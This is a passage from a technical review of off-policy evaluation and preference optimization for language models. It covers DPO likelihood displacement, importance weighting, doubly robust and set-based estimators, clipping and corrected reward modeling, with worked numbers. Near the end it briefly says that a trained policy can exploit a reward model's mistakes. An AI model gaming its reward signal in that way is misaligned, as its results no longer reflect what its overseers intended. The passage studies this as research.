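In practice, the likelihood of chosen responses often falls during training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses fell over a whole test set. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency for both probabilities to go to zero. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities.

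In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen responses' log-probability. It is benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They tested it in a very simple setting, where the prompt contained a statement and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They first trained each model to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs.

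| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The first three cases are catastrophic, and in each one the preferred and rejected tokens have similar meanings. A made-up example shows why the similarity matters. A language model represents its current context as a vector and each token as another vector, and a token's logit is the dot product of the two. Suppose the token vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the context vector in the direction of their difference, (1, 0). Each unit of movement lowers the logit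 of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, so the gap between them widens as intended, but it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 1. If the three tokens start at probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, three units of movement raise "Yes" to 96%.

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) gives a general formula. Let s_c and s_r be the gradients, with respect to the model's parameters, of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. For DPO on a single pair, the formula reduces to

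rate of change of log π(y_c) ∝ ‖s_c‖² − ⟨s_c, s_r⟩

The chosen response becomes less likely when the two gradients overlap by more than the squared length of its own gradient.

Razin and colleagues derive a similar test that needs no gradients. Add up the model's internal vectors over all token positions in each response, and call the totals H_c and H_r. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

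CHES = ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ − ‖H_c‖²

Training on a pair with a high score is likely to lower the probability of the chosen response. On UltraFeedback and another dataset, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to this displacement, while other similarity measures did not.

This effect can make a model less safe. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability shifted from the preferred refusals to harmful responses. Removing pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate chosen responses.

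However, this filter can introduce its own bias. The score depends on which response won, and the totals grow with length. If two responses point in the same direction but one is twice as long, the pair scores much higher when the shorter one wins. The filter would then mostly remove pairs that the shorter response won, leaving a pool that favours long responses. An analyst should compare the lengths of chosen and rejected responses before and after filtering.

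Displacement is also a particular risk in mathematics, because few possible responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point and lists several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

### How inverse propensity scoring handles missing actions

Search and recommendation logs have similar gaps. Sachdeva and colleagues study them as contextual bandits, in which a system sees a context (like a prompt), takes one action (a response) and records a reward (a score). Inverse propensity scoring estimates a new policy's reward by averaging r · π/μ over the log, where r is the recorded reward, and π and μ are the probabilities of the logged action under the new policy and the logging policy. An action missing from the log adds nothing to this average, so the method treats its reward as zero.

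The estimate therefore depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. In the four-response example, a policy that always gives C has an estimated reward of 2, and one that always gives D has an estimated reward of 0. Subtracting 3 from every reward should not change which policy is better, but it lowers C's estimate to −1 and leaves D's at 0. The method would then choose D, even if D were the worst response. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, the policy with the highest estimate can have a true reward below the best candidate's by as much as the range of rewards multiplied by the largest support divergence among the candidates.

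They compare several remedies:

- Forbid every action that the logging policy could not take.
- Give missing actions the lowest possible reward.
- Predict the rewards of missing actions with a regression model.
- Limit the support divergence of the new policy to a chosen value.

The researchers tested these methods on image classification, with labels as actions, and on credit-card data. Forbidding actions did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best one. Limiting the support divergence did well on both datasets, as did the doubly robust method, which relies on a regression model. But the methods that used regression did much worse when the regression model had fewer input features, while limiting the support divergence worked as well as before. With that limit, accuracy on images was 88.4% when 43% of actions were missing and 84.7% when 81% were missing.

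The limit is practical because the support divergence is easy to estimate from the log:

average of π(y | x)/μ(y | x) over records + D(π | μ) = 1 (on average)

For the ideal policy in the four-response example, the average ratio is 0.085 + 0.173 + 0.314 = 0.57, which leaves a probability of 0.43 for D. The calculation requires only the saved probability of each logged response and its probability under the new policy.

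None of these remedies shows whether a missing action is good. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) collects new data for the missing actions and uses the logged data for the rest.

### Checks on a real pool

An analyst with a language model can run five checks, most of them on samples from the current model.

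| Check | Method | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of logged responses | Compute the log-probabilities of held-out chosen and rejected responses during training | Both fall while the gap widens |
| Average ratio | Average π/μ over all responses that the logging policy generated | The average is well below 1 |
| Tail of the density ratio | Sample from the current model and compute π/μ for each sample | The largest few percent of ratios are huge |
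| Distance from the pool | Compare the features of the samples with those of the pool | Samples are more unusual than held-out pool responses |
| Reward-model disagreement | Train several reward models on the pool and score the samples | They disagree more on samples than on held-out pool responses |

Falling likelihood means that probability has moved to other responses, but someone has to read samples to find out whether those responses are better. A few tokens can also cause most of the fall. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to such outliers. If three tokens in a 300-token response drop from a probability of 0.5 to 0.025, the whole response becomes 8,000 times less likely, even though the other 297 tokens haven't changed. Individual tokens are therefore worth checking as well as the total.

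High likelihood under the reference policy does not prove coverage either. A pool containing only response A would have high likelihood, because the policy produces A more often than any other response, but it would lack the other 60% of the policy's output.

The average ratio works best when there are few possible actions. Sachdeva and colleagues set every logging probability below 0.01 to zero, so no ratio could exceed 100. The number of records their guarantee requires grows with the inverse square of the smallest nonzero probability, which makes the guarantee impractical for whole responses. Suppose the current model gives some response half the time and the logging policy gives it once in a million. A pool of 10,000 responses to that prompt will probably not contain it, which would make the average about 0.5 too low. The check would then indicate that the logging policy never gives the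 response, when it only gives it very rarely, although for a fixed pool the consequence is much the same.

The tail check requires more than the average log-ratio, which can hide a few extreme samples. If 98% of samples have a ratio near 1 and 2% have a ratio of e⁵⁰, the average log-ratio is only 1. The same ratios determine the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative as the weighted ones. But ratios grow with length. A model that gives each token a 5% higher probability than the logging policy did has a ratio of about 2 million after 300 tokens, even if the logging policy often expressed the same idea in other words. Comparing samples of similar length helps. The check also requires the logging policy's probabilities, which many pools lack.

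Comparing responses by their features avoids the problem of exact wording. The analyst can turn each response into a vector with a language model and compute the score from the linear example, using held-out pool responses as the baseline. The score misses differences that the features don't capture. For example, a correct proof and one with a wrong sign can have almost the same vector, so a sample can lie close to the pool and still be bad.

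Reward-model disagreement has a similar weakness. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the analyst should compare each sample's score with that of a logged response to the same prompt. Large disagreement is good evidence that the pool does not determine the answer, but agreement may only mean that the reward models extrapolate in the same way. In the case of the worked examples, every linear reward model fitted to the first two answers would score the third 4.5 above the second, even if its true reward was 3.5 below. A few hundred new comparisons between the model's own samples and logged responses would reveal an error like this.

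## Scoring a new model on old feedback

Before paying for new labels, a team with a pool of judged responses often wants to know how the same judges would rate a different model. Estimating this from the existing data is called off-policy evaluation.

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) treats scoring a new model on old feedback as a ranking problem, like the search results discussed earlier. Each prompt has L candidate responses. The logging policy draws an ordered list of K different responses, choosing the first by its own probabilities and each later one from the remaining candidates, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. A person then reorders the list by preference. The probability that the person ranks response i first is exp(r_i) divided by the sum of exp(r) over the list, and the same rule then applies to the remaining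 responses. This is the Plackett–Luce model, which reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when K = 2.

Bhargava and colleagues define a policy's value as the chance that the first response in its list is also the person's first choice. An analyst could count these matches if the new policy had generated the lists, but has to estimate how often they would occur when the lists come from another policy.

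### Three basic estimators

The direct method fits a reward model to the logged rankings, draws lists from the new policy π, and averages the predicted chance of a match. It needs only samples from π, but any error in the reward model passes straight into the estimate.

Inverse propensity scoring needs no reward model. It counts the actual matches and weights each by a density ratio:

V_IPS = average over logged lists of [ π(list)/μ(list) ] · match

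Here match is 1 if the first response in the list is the person's first choice and 0 otherwise. As with clicks, the estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are right, but it is noisy when π and μ differ.

The doubly robust estimator combines the two:

V_DR = direct estimate + average over logged lists of [ π(list)/μ(list) ] · (match − predicted chance of a match)

If the reward model is correct, the last bracket averages to zero, which leaves the direct estimate. If the probabilities are correct, the weighted predictions cancel the direct estimate on average, which leaves the IPS estimate.

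The doubly robust estimator is also usually less noisy. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the exact variance of a weighted average of M samples:

variance = (1/M) · ( sum over y of π(y)² f(y)² / μ(y) − θ² )

where f is the quantity being averaged and θ its true mean under π. A large ratio π/μ does little harm where f is small, and subtracting a good prediction makes f small.

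### Weighting sets instead of ordered lists

Under the Plackett–Luce model, the person's verdict depends on which responses are in the list but not on the order in which the policy drew them. Bhargava and colleagues use this to improve on IPS. Their SetIPS estimator weights each record by the probability of the set S, and replaces the match with the chance that π would have put the person's favourite, a*, first:

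V_SetIPS = average over logged lists of [ π(S)/μ(S) ] · π(a* first | S)

In the four-response example, suppose the new policy never gives D, which is missing from the pool. Its probabilities for A, B and C are 0.149, 0.303 and 0.549, which are the ideal policy's rescaled to leave out D. The logging policy's are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. With lists of two, the weights are:

| Ordered list | Probability under μ | Probability under π | List weight | Set weight |
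|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.450 | 0.053 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| B, A | 0.257 | 0.064 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| A, C | 0.150 | 0.096 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| C, A | 0.067 | 0.181 | 2.71 | 1.28 |
| B, C | 0.043 | 0.238 | 5.56 | 7.96 |
| C, B | 0.033 | 0.368 | 11.04 | 7.96 |

Each set weight is an average of the two list weights, so the set weights vary less. The second change reduces the variance more. When a person prefers C to B, IPS counts the record as 11.04 if the log lists C first and as zero if it lists B first. SetIPS counts it as 7.96 × 0.61 = 4.83 in either order. Both estimators average 0.57, the true value, but the variance per record is 3.46 for IPS and 1.32 for SetIPS, so IPS would need 2.6 times as many records to be as precise.

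(The paper computes the chance that π puts a response first as its probability divided by the total for the set. That is correct only if the list includes every candidate. Here it would give an average of 0.61. The 0.57 comes from using the probabilities of the two orders.)

The advantage grows with longer lists. If people rank all seven candidates, only one set is possible and its weight is always 1, whereas IPS has to weight 5,040 possible orders.

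### Experiments with ranked lists

Bhargava and colleagues first simulated prompts with seven candidates each. In each of 50 runs, they estimated the values of five policies, using 3,000 logged lists of two candidates by default. When the reward model had the right form, the set-based version of the doubly robust estimator had the smallest error, followed by the ordinary version. Adding noise to the reward model's inputs made the direct method worse than the IPS estimators, while the doubly robust estimators were less affected. IPS was the worst method when people ranked all seven candidates.

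They then used 500 prompts from Nectar, a dataset with seven responses to each prompt from popular models. Phi-3 was the logging policy, and the policies to evaluate were Phi-3, Llama 3, and mixtures of the two. SetIPS did best for lists of three or more, and IPS did worst at every length. The direct method worked well for lists of two, but this is weak evidence for the method because the top two responses were usually so close that guessing 0.5 was nearly right.

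Neither experiment resembles open-ended generation, where a model has too many possible responses to list. The researchers computed how likely Phi-3 and Llama 3 were to give each of the seven Nectar responses, which neither model had written, then rescaled those seven probabilities to sum to one.

Another limit is that value measures agreement about the order of answers, not their quality. A model that can choose only among seven terrible answers has a value of 1 if it always puts the best of them first.

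### How many records the weights leave

A more useful value is the chance that the new model's response beats one from a fixed group of opponents, which is how *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) defines it. If the opponents are the pool's own responses, only one response in each comparison needs a weight. In the example, A, B and C beat a random response from the pool 39%, 62% and 80% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, so the new model's true win rate is 68%.

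The weights for A, B and C are about 0.25, 1.01 and 5.49. The formula for their effective sample size is:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For 1,000 records, the effective sample size is about 298. If the value depends on both responses in a pair, and the two were drawn independently, each record's weight is the product of two ratios and the effective sample size for 1,000 pairs falls to about 89.

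With 1,000 records, the IPS estimate of the win rate has a standard error of 0.046. The doubly robust estimate's standard error is 0.024 if the reward model predicts win rates accurately. If the reward model instead predicts a 70% win rate for C, the direct estimate is 0.63, which is 0.05 too low, and the weighted correction adds back that 0.05 on average.

Long responses are much harder, because a response's ratio is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, show that if the token ratios are independent, then

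variance of the weight = (1 + χ²₁)(1 + χ²₂) … (1 + χ²_H) − 1

where χ²_t measures how far the two policies differ at token t and H is the number of tokens. Changing a choice between two tokens from 50–50 to 55–45 gives χ² = 0.01. If every token in a 300-token response involves a change of that size, the average squared weight is 1.01³⁰⁰, or about 20. Then 1,000 responses are worth about 50, and 1,000 pairs fewer than three.

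The distribution of the weights makes this hard to notice. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) found that the logarithm of the ratio is roughly normal, with a spread that grows with the square root of the length. Most weights are therefore far below 1, and a few enormous ones keep the average at 1. In the 300-token case, the typical weight is about 0.22. A feedback log that happens to miss the enormous weights will give an estimate that is too low.

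The doubly robust estimator has the same problem. Xiang and colleagues prove that when the average weight in a log is close to zero, the correction nearly vanishes and the reward model's error remains. Suppose the direct estimate is too low by 0.10, the reward model underestimates the reward of every logged response by at most 0.3, and the weights average 0.05. The correction can then add back at most 0.015 of the missing 0.10.

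Taking the 300th root of a 300-token response's weight makes the numbers manageable but removes the correction. A weight of 5.49 becomes 1.006. Zhang and colleagues point out that such length-normalised ratios, which some training methods use, give a biased correction for the change of policy.

### Clipping and self-normalisation

Clipping replaces every weight above some limit with the limit. With a limit of 2, each record of C in the example has a weight of 2 instead of 5.49. The average estimate of the win rate then drops from the true value of 0.68 to 0.40, so the policy would appear to lose to the pool. When scores cannot be negative, clipping can only lower the estimate, and it lowers it most for policies that favour good responses the old model rarely gave.

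A high clipping limit is safer when there are few possible actions. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) clipped ratios at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. But it evaluated the coaching system's choice of tool and style, not its exact words. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) compares several ways of shrinking large weights that are gentler than clipping, for use in training policies. It reports that its own method did best, especially when the logging policy was poor.

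Self-normalisation divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. It raises the estimate from the clipped weights in the example from 0.40 to 0.62. Clipping increases the effective sample size from 298 to 571, even though the estimate is still further from the truth than the unclipped one. Effective sample size can improve while bias gets worse because it measures noise.

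Self-normalisation introduces its own bias. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that record's result, whatever the new policy is. The bias shrinks as records accumulate, but it can shrink very slowly when the weights are extreme.

Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, show how badly reweighting old feedback can fail on real data. They used more than 100 million banner ads from Criteo, each with one to six products that the logging policy had picked partly at random. One policy they evaluated picked products uniformly at random, and its importance weights should average 1 for every banner size.

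| Products per banner | Average weight | Clicks per 10,000, IPS | Clicks per 10,000, self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 48.0 | 48.8 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 39.6 | 42.5 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 58.6 | 157.3 |

For banners with five products, the 99% confidence interval for the average weight ran from 0.26 to 0.49, which excludes the true value of 1. The usual formula for the interval fails because the log contains too few of the rare banners with very large weights. Lefortier and colleagues advise reporting both estimates, and they restricted their benchmark to banners with one product.

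### A test on language-model logs

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested these methods on whole responses to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Llama 3.3 70B was the logging policy. GPT-5, in place of people, supplied the trusted scores, and a much cheaper model scored every response.

They also tried to stabilise the weights by replacing them with smoother ones based on the cheap judge's scores. The last column of the table gives the share of logged responses that are typical of the new model. A response counts as typical if its average log-probability per token under the new model is above the 10th percentile for the new model's own responses.

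| New model | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilised | Typical logged responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new random seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Same model, different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful model | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

Self-normalised IPS put pairs of models in the right order 38% of the time, and IPS with stabilised weights did so 47% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. An effective sample size of 95% means that the weights are nearly equal, so the estimate is close to the plain average of the old scores, whichever model is being evaluated.

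The first row shows a separate problem, which is that the measured probabilities were unreliable. The two policies are identical, so every weight should be 1 and the effective sample size should be 100%, but it was 26%. The cause may be differences in how the hosting service split text into tokens or added up the probabilities. Saving the probabilities during generation only partly solves this, since the analyst must still compute the new model's probability for each old response.

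Landesberg and Narayan recommend relying on logged data only if at least 70% of it is typical of the new model. This threshold is a useful warning sign but not a sufficient test. In their formula for the smallest possible standard error, low typicality inflates the error by a factor of about 2 for the 405B model and 1.3 for the changed system prompt, but they estimate the total inflation at factors of 24 and 61, respectively. Most of the inflation therefore comes from mismatches among the typical responses.

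The method that worked generates new responses but collects no new trusted labels for most of them. The new model answers the same prompts, the cheap judge scores the answers, and a curve fitted on labelled responses from the old model converts these scores to the trusted scale. With an adjustment for length, this method ordered pairs of models correctly 94% of the time. It needs no weights, but it assumes that the judge makes the same errors on the new model's responses as on the old one's. For the unhelpful model, the converted scores were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan found this by checking against trusted labels, and they suggest collecting 50 to 200 such labels for each new model.

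### When the probabilities are missing

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not let users compute the probability of a given text under their chat models, according to Landesberg and Narayan. An analyst can instead train a classifier to tell old responses from new ones and convert its output into a density ratio, but this ratio has its own errors.

Xiang and colleagues' method, OTROPE, corrects AI judges' scores for the new model's responses using the judges' errors on old responses that people labelled. It weights those old responses using optimal transport rather than density ratios. It converts every response to a vector that represents its meaning, then chooses the weights that make the old vectors match the new ones with the least total movement.

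The test hid the human verdicts on the target models. The table gives the average error in the estimated win rate. Several small models voted to produce the AI judgements in every row except the last.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mix of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS with estimated ratios | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.263 |
| Doubly robust with estimated ratios | 0.130 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
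| Unweighted correction | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| OTROPE | 0.029 | 0.013 | 0.066 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.164 |

OTROPE did best in all three cases, but on the mixed target its error varied across ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.059, almost as large as the error itself. The results also depend on the vectors. When simple word counts replaced them, the doubly robust method did slightly better than OTROPE for GPT-4, with an error of 0.105 against 0.114. The theory requires responses with similar vectors to have similar judging errors, which is doubtful when the vectors don't reflect a small but decisive mistake.

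When a pool comes from several models, the choice of weights matters even if all the probabilities are available. Suppose two models each wrote half of the pool, and one gives C 2% of the time and the other 18%. Weighting each record using the probability from the model that wrote it gives C a weight of 27.4 or 3.0. Using the pool's overall probability of 10% gives 5.49 in both cases. Both methods are unbiased, but C adds almost three times as much to the average squared weight under the first method. The overall probability requires every model's probability for every response, so it can't be calculated if even one model is closed. The analyst can then weight only the open models' responses and keep the closed models' responses as opponents.

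### Logs that contain only the top answer

Many commercial systems always return their most probable answer. That answer's propensity is 1 and every other answer's is 0, so there is nothing to reweight. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, studied this in machine translation, where a service shows one translation of each sentence and records a score for it. Without a correction, the estimated value of a new policy is

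V = average over records of score · π(logged translation)

*Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) proves that a policy can maximise this estimate by giving every logged translation a probability of 1, including the bad ones. Suppose the log has a translation scored 0.9 and a translation of a different sentence scored 0.2. The estimate is highest, at 0.55, for a policy that always repeats both.

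Self-normalisation removes this flaw but introduces another. The estimate becomes (0.9π₁ + 0.2π₂)/(π₁ + π₂), which reaches its maximum of 0.9 whenever π₂ is zero, even if π₁ is only 0.01. Even if the second translation scored 0.89, the policy that maximises the estimate would never produce it. The probability taken from that translation may go to a worse one, because nothing controls where it goes. IPS has the same two flaws when the logging policy is random.

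The remedy is to add a reward model that scores every possible translation, as in the doubly robust estimator. Lawrence and colleagues used this approach to adapt a German–English system to TED talks, with simulated feedback. The system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, started at 22.8. It rose by 0.7 points with self-normalisation alone, by 1.4 with the reward model as well, and by 2.0 when they also tuned the reward model's influence. With randomly sampled logs, the best gain was almost the same, at 2.1 points.

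They suggest that varied inputs made up for the lack of random outputs. The same phrase appears in many sentences and gets different translations, so the log contains some comparisons between those translations. Their system scored translations with a small set of shared features, which helps such comparisons generalise. They also note that normalising over the whole log would be hard with neural networks because it requires too much memory.

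Even with random logs, Lawrence and colleagues could not estimate a system's quality precisely enough to detect the gains from training. With 10,000 randomly sampled translations, their estimates of another system's BLEU score were off by 4.0 to 8.0 points on TED talks and by 1.0 to 7.8 points on news. Most of these errors were larger than the gains from training.

### Choosing an estimator

The choice depends mainly on whether the new model can generate responses and on what the audit of the pool recovered.

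| What is available | Estimator | When to refuse an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New responses and a judge calibrated on old labels | Direct method | A small labelled sample shows that the judge's average error has changed |
| Reliable probabilities, with short answers or a very similar model | Doubly robust, with IPS and self-normalised IPS as checks | The average weight is far from 1, or the estimates disagree |
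| Rankings from a short, known list of candidates | Set-based doubly robust | The new model often gives responses outside the list |
| New responses but no probabilities | OTROPE or a similar method | The answer changes with the choice of vectors |
| Only the old system's top answers | Direct method, reported as a prediction | The new answers differ clearly from the logged ones |

For a win rate, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. An effective size of 400 gives a margin of about five percentage points. In Landesberg and Narayan's test, the 405B model had 4,961 records but an effective size of only about 35. That gives a margin of about 17 points, which is too wide to separate most competing models. Clipping would shrink the calculated margin but not necessarily the actual error, so the analyst should calculate the margin before clipping.

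An analyst who can't report a model's absolute score may still be able to report a ranking. The judge's error of 0.31 made the unhelpful model's score wrong, but the model still came last by a wide margin. A ranking is reliable only if the gap between the models' scores is larger than any plausible difference between the judge's errors on them. Estimating that difference requires at least a few labels on the new model's responses.

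## Changing the training loss to correct for the pool

The density ratios used to estimate a new model's score from old feedback can also be used in the training loss. One approach reweights the pool's comparisons to roughly match the mixture of responses that the current policy would generate. Another limits how far training moves the policy towards responses that the pool hardly covers. Neither approach adds feedback on responses missing from the pool.

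### Reweighting the reward model's data

In ordinary RLHF, engineers fit the reward model once on logged responses, and the policy then moves away from those responses. A misspecified reward model, like a misspecified policy under DPO, makes its largest errors on responses that are rare in the log, which may be the ones the policy now gives. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model with weights that change as the policy changes.

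The weight comes from the probability of a record. If a policy π writes both responses independently, a record has probability

P(x) · π(y_c | x) · π(y_r | x) · P(y_c beats y_r | x)

up to a constant. Dividing by the same expression for the logging policy μ cancels the prompt and the verdict, which leaves

w = [ π(y_c | x) / μ(y_c | x) ] · [ π(y_r | x) / μ(y_r | x) ]

Multiplying each record's loss by w gives, on average, the loss on fresh comparisons from π. This holds only if μ gives nonzero probability to every response that π can produce.

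The error bound assumes that no weight exceeds W and no record's loss exceeds C_l. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(fitted model) − L(best model) ≤ 4W · R_N + W · C_l · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / N )

Here L is the loss on comparisons from π, N is the number of records, and R_N measures how easily this type of reward model can fit random labels. R_N usually shrinks like 1/√N, so doubling W requires four times as many records for the same guarantee. In the four-response example, the pair B and C has a weight of 5.5 under the policy that never gives D, so the guarantee needs about 30 times as many records as an unweighted one. For long responses, W is so large that the bound is useless. The bound also covers only the reward model's loss and doesn't guarantee a good policy.

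The full method is a loop:

1. Train a reward model on the pool with equal weights.
2. Train the policy against it on 100,000 generated responses, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
3. Compute w for every logged pair under the new policy, and retrain the reward model on the same labels.
4. Make the new policy the reference for the KL penalty, reset the optimiser and PPO's reward predictor, and return to step 2.

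The main test was summarising Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of people, labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries and later judged the trained models against reference summaries. The table gives win rates, averaged over three runs for Pythia 1B and taken from single runs for the others.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
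| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 70.3% |
| Weighted preference optimization | 47.0% | 77.1% | 64.5% | 71.5% |
| PPO (a close relative for 6.9B) | 62.9% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 64.9% |
| Corrected, two rounds | 71.4% | 87.7% | 63.4% | 78.6% |
| Corrected, three rounds | 73.6% | 89.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% |

The gains on a chatbot task were smaller, from 21.3% to 24.5% for Pythia 1B and from 66.1% to 69.5% for Qwen. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgements for summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4%.

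### How much the weights contribute

The improvement is large, but the weights probably explain little of it. To keep the variance down, Ackermann and colleagues flattened them heavily in every main language experiment. With p for the probability of a logged pair, they used

w = ( p_π / (0.9 · p_μ + 0.1 · p_π) )^0.001

The fraction cannot exceed 10, and 10 to the power 0.001 is about 1.002, so no pair's weight can rise by more than about 0.2%. A pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely keeps about 90% of its weight. The reward model is therefore retrained on nearly the same data as before.

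They suggest that this power roughly averages the ratios over the tokens of a 106-token chat response. But averaging over 106 tokens would require a power of about 0.01, ten times the one they used. They also tried powers from 0.001 to 0.03 on the summarisation task. Win rates after two rounds ranged from 70.0% to 74.4%, with no upward trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO. At a power of 0.03, the pair in the last paragraph would keep only 5% of its weight, so a much stronger correction did no better than a very weak one.

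An ablation with a single random seed suggests another cause, moving the KL reference to the latest policy. PPO alone reached 59.6%, and resetting its reward predictor and optimiser gave 60.0%. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three, so moving the reference achieved about two thirds of the three-round gain. The remaining four points are not much larger than the variation between runs in the main test, where standard deviations were 1.7 to 2.9 points.

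Retraining the reward model could also help regardless of the weights, because a new model may make different mistakes, so the policy can no longer exploit the old ones. None of the ablations retrains the reward model with equal weights, which would separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the weights.

The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem with a two-dimensional action, a reward model with four hidden units, and no flattening. Ordinary PPO stalled, while the corrected version came close to the best policy in three rounds, so the principle works when the ratios are manageable.

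### Weighted preference optimization

In *WPO* (weighted preference optimization), Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) weight the DPO loss without using the logging policy. They derive the weights by supposing that we draw pairs of responses from the current policy and keep only those with a recorded preference in the pool. Each recorded pair would then appear in proportion to π(y_c | x) · π(y_r | x), so WPO multiplies the pair's DPO loss by that product.

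Ackermann and colleagues object that the weight should also divide by the probabilities under μ. Otherwise, the weight is a true correction only if the logging policy was uniform. The earlier example shows the difference. Responses E, F and G have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has one parameter, θ, which raises E and lowers F. The table assumes β = 1, unlimited data, and weights that change with the policy.

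| Pool | Weight on each pair | θ after training | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% E against G | None (DPO) | 0.60 | 1.87 |
| 90% E against G | Probability under π (WPO) | 0.84 | 1.85 |
| 90% E against G | Probability under π divided by share of the pool | −0.87 | 2.36 |
| Equal shares | Probability under π (WPO) | −0.87 | 2.36 |

The best θ for the KL-penalised objective is −1.00. In the uneven pool, WPO makes DPO's error slightly worse. Training initially makes E more likely, which gives even more weight to the pairs of E and G that caused the problem. The full ratio recovers most of the lost reward, but its final weights are 12.5 for F against G and 0.12 for E against G, so 1,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 108.

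A pool with no repeated text is uniform in the sense used by the original derivation, which counts each distinct pair once. But the pool may contain a hundred wordings of the same kind of answer, each with its own weight. Because a language model generalises across wordings, the kinds of answer the logging policy produces most often still have more influence.

Whole-response probabilities are too small to use directly, so WPO uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. It also divides each token's probability by the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. This sum is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. If the possible tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 0.54 and the adjusted values are 1.30, 0.37 and 0.19. The adjustment keeps prompts from getting too little weight in the loss merely because the model is less certain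 on them.

Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback reached a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 24.4% with WPO, compared with 20.6% with DPO, averaged over five runs. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the rates were 33.8% and 28.2%. Without the token adjustment, WPO brought Mistral to 22.0%. Ackermann and colleagues tested this unadjusted version and describe its improvement over DPO as consistent, but it beat DPO in three of their six comparisons and lost in the other three.

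Zhou and colleagues also found that weighting only by the rejected response's probability worked about as well as the full method, while weighting only by the chosen response's probability did worse than plain DPO in most settings. A correction for the pool would need both weights, so WPO more plausibly helps by shrinking the updates on rejected responses that the model almost never gives. DPO can push these responses down as hard as likely ones, which removes hardly any probability but still disturbs parameters that other responses share.

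*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that WPO can still make the chosen response less likely because it reweights each pair but keeps DPO's objective.

### Importance-sampled and doubly robust losses

Other methods put the ratio to the original policy back into the loss. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses this ratio to estimate an on-policy objective from offline pairs, because DPO-type losses restrain the policy only weakly once it has moved far from the reference. *SIPO* (2025) does something similar for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. It clips a separate weight at each step instead of using one very large ratio for the whole image.

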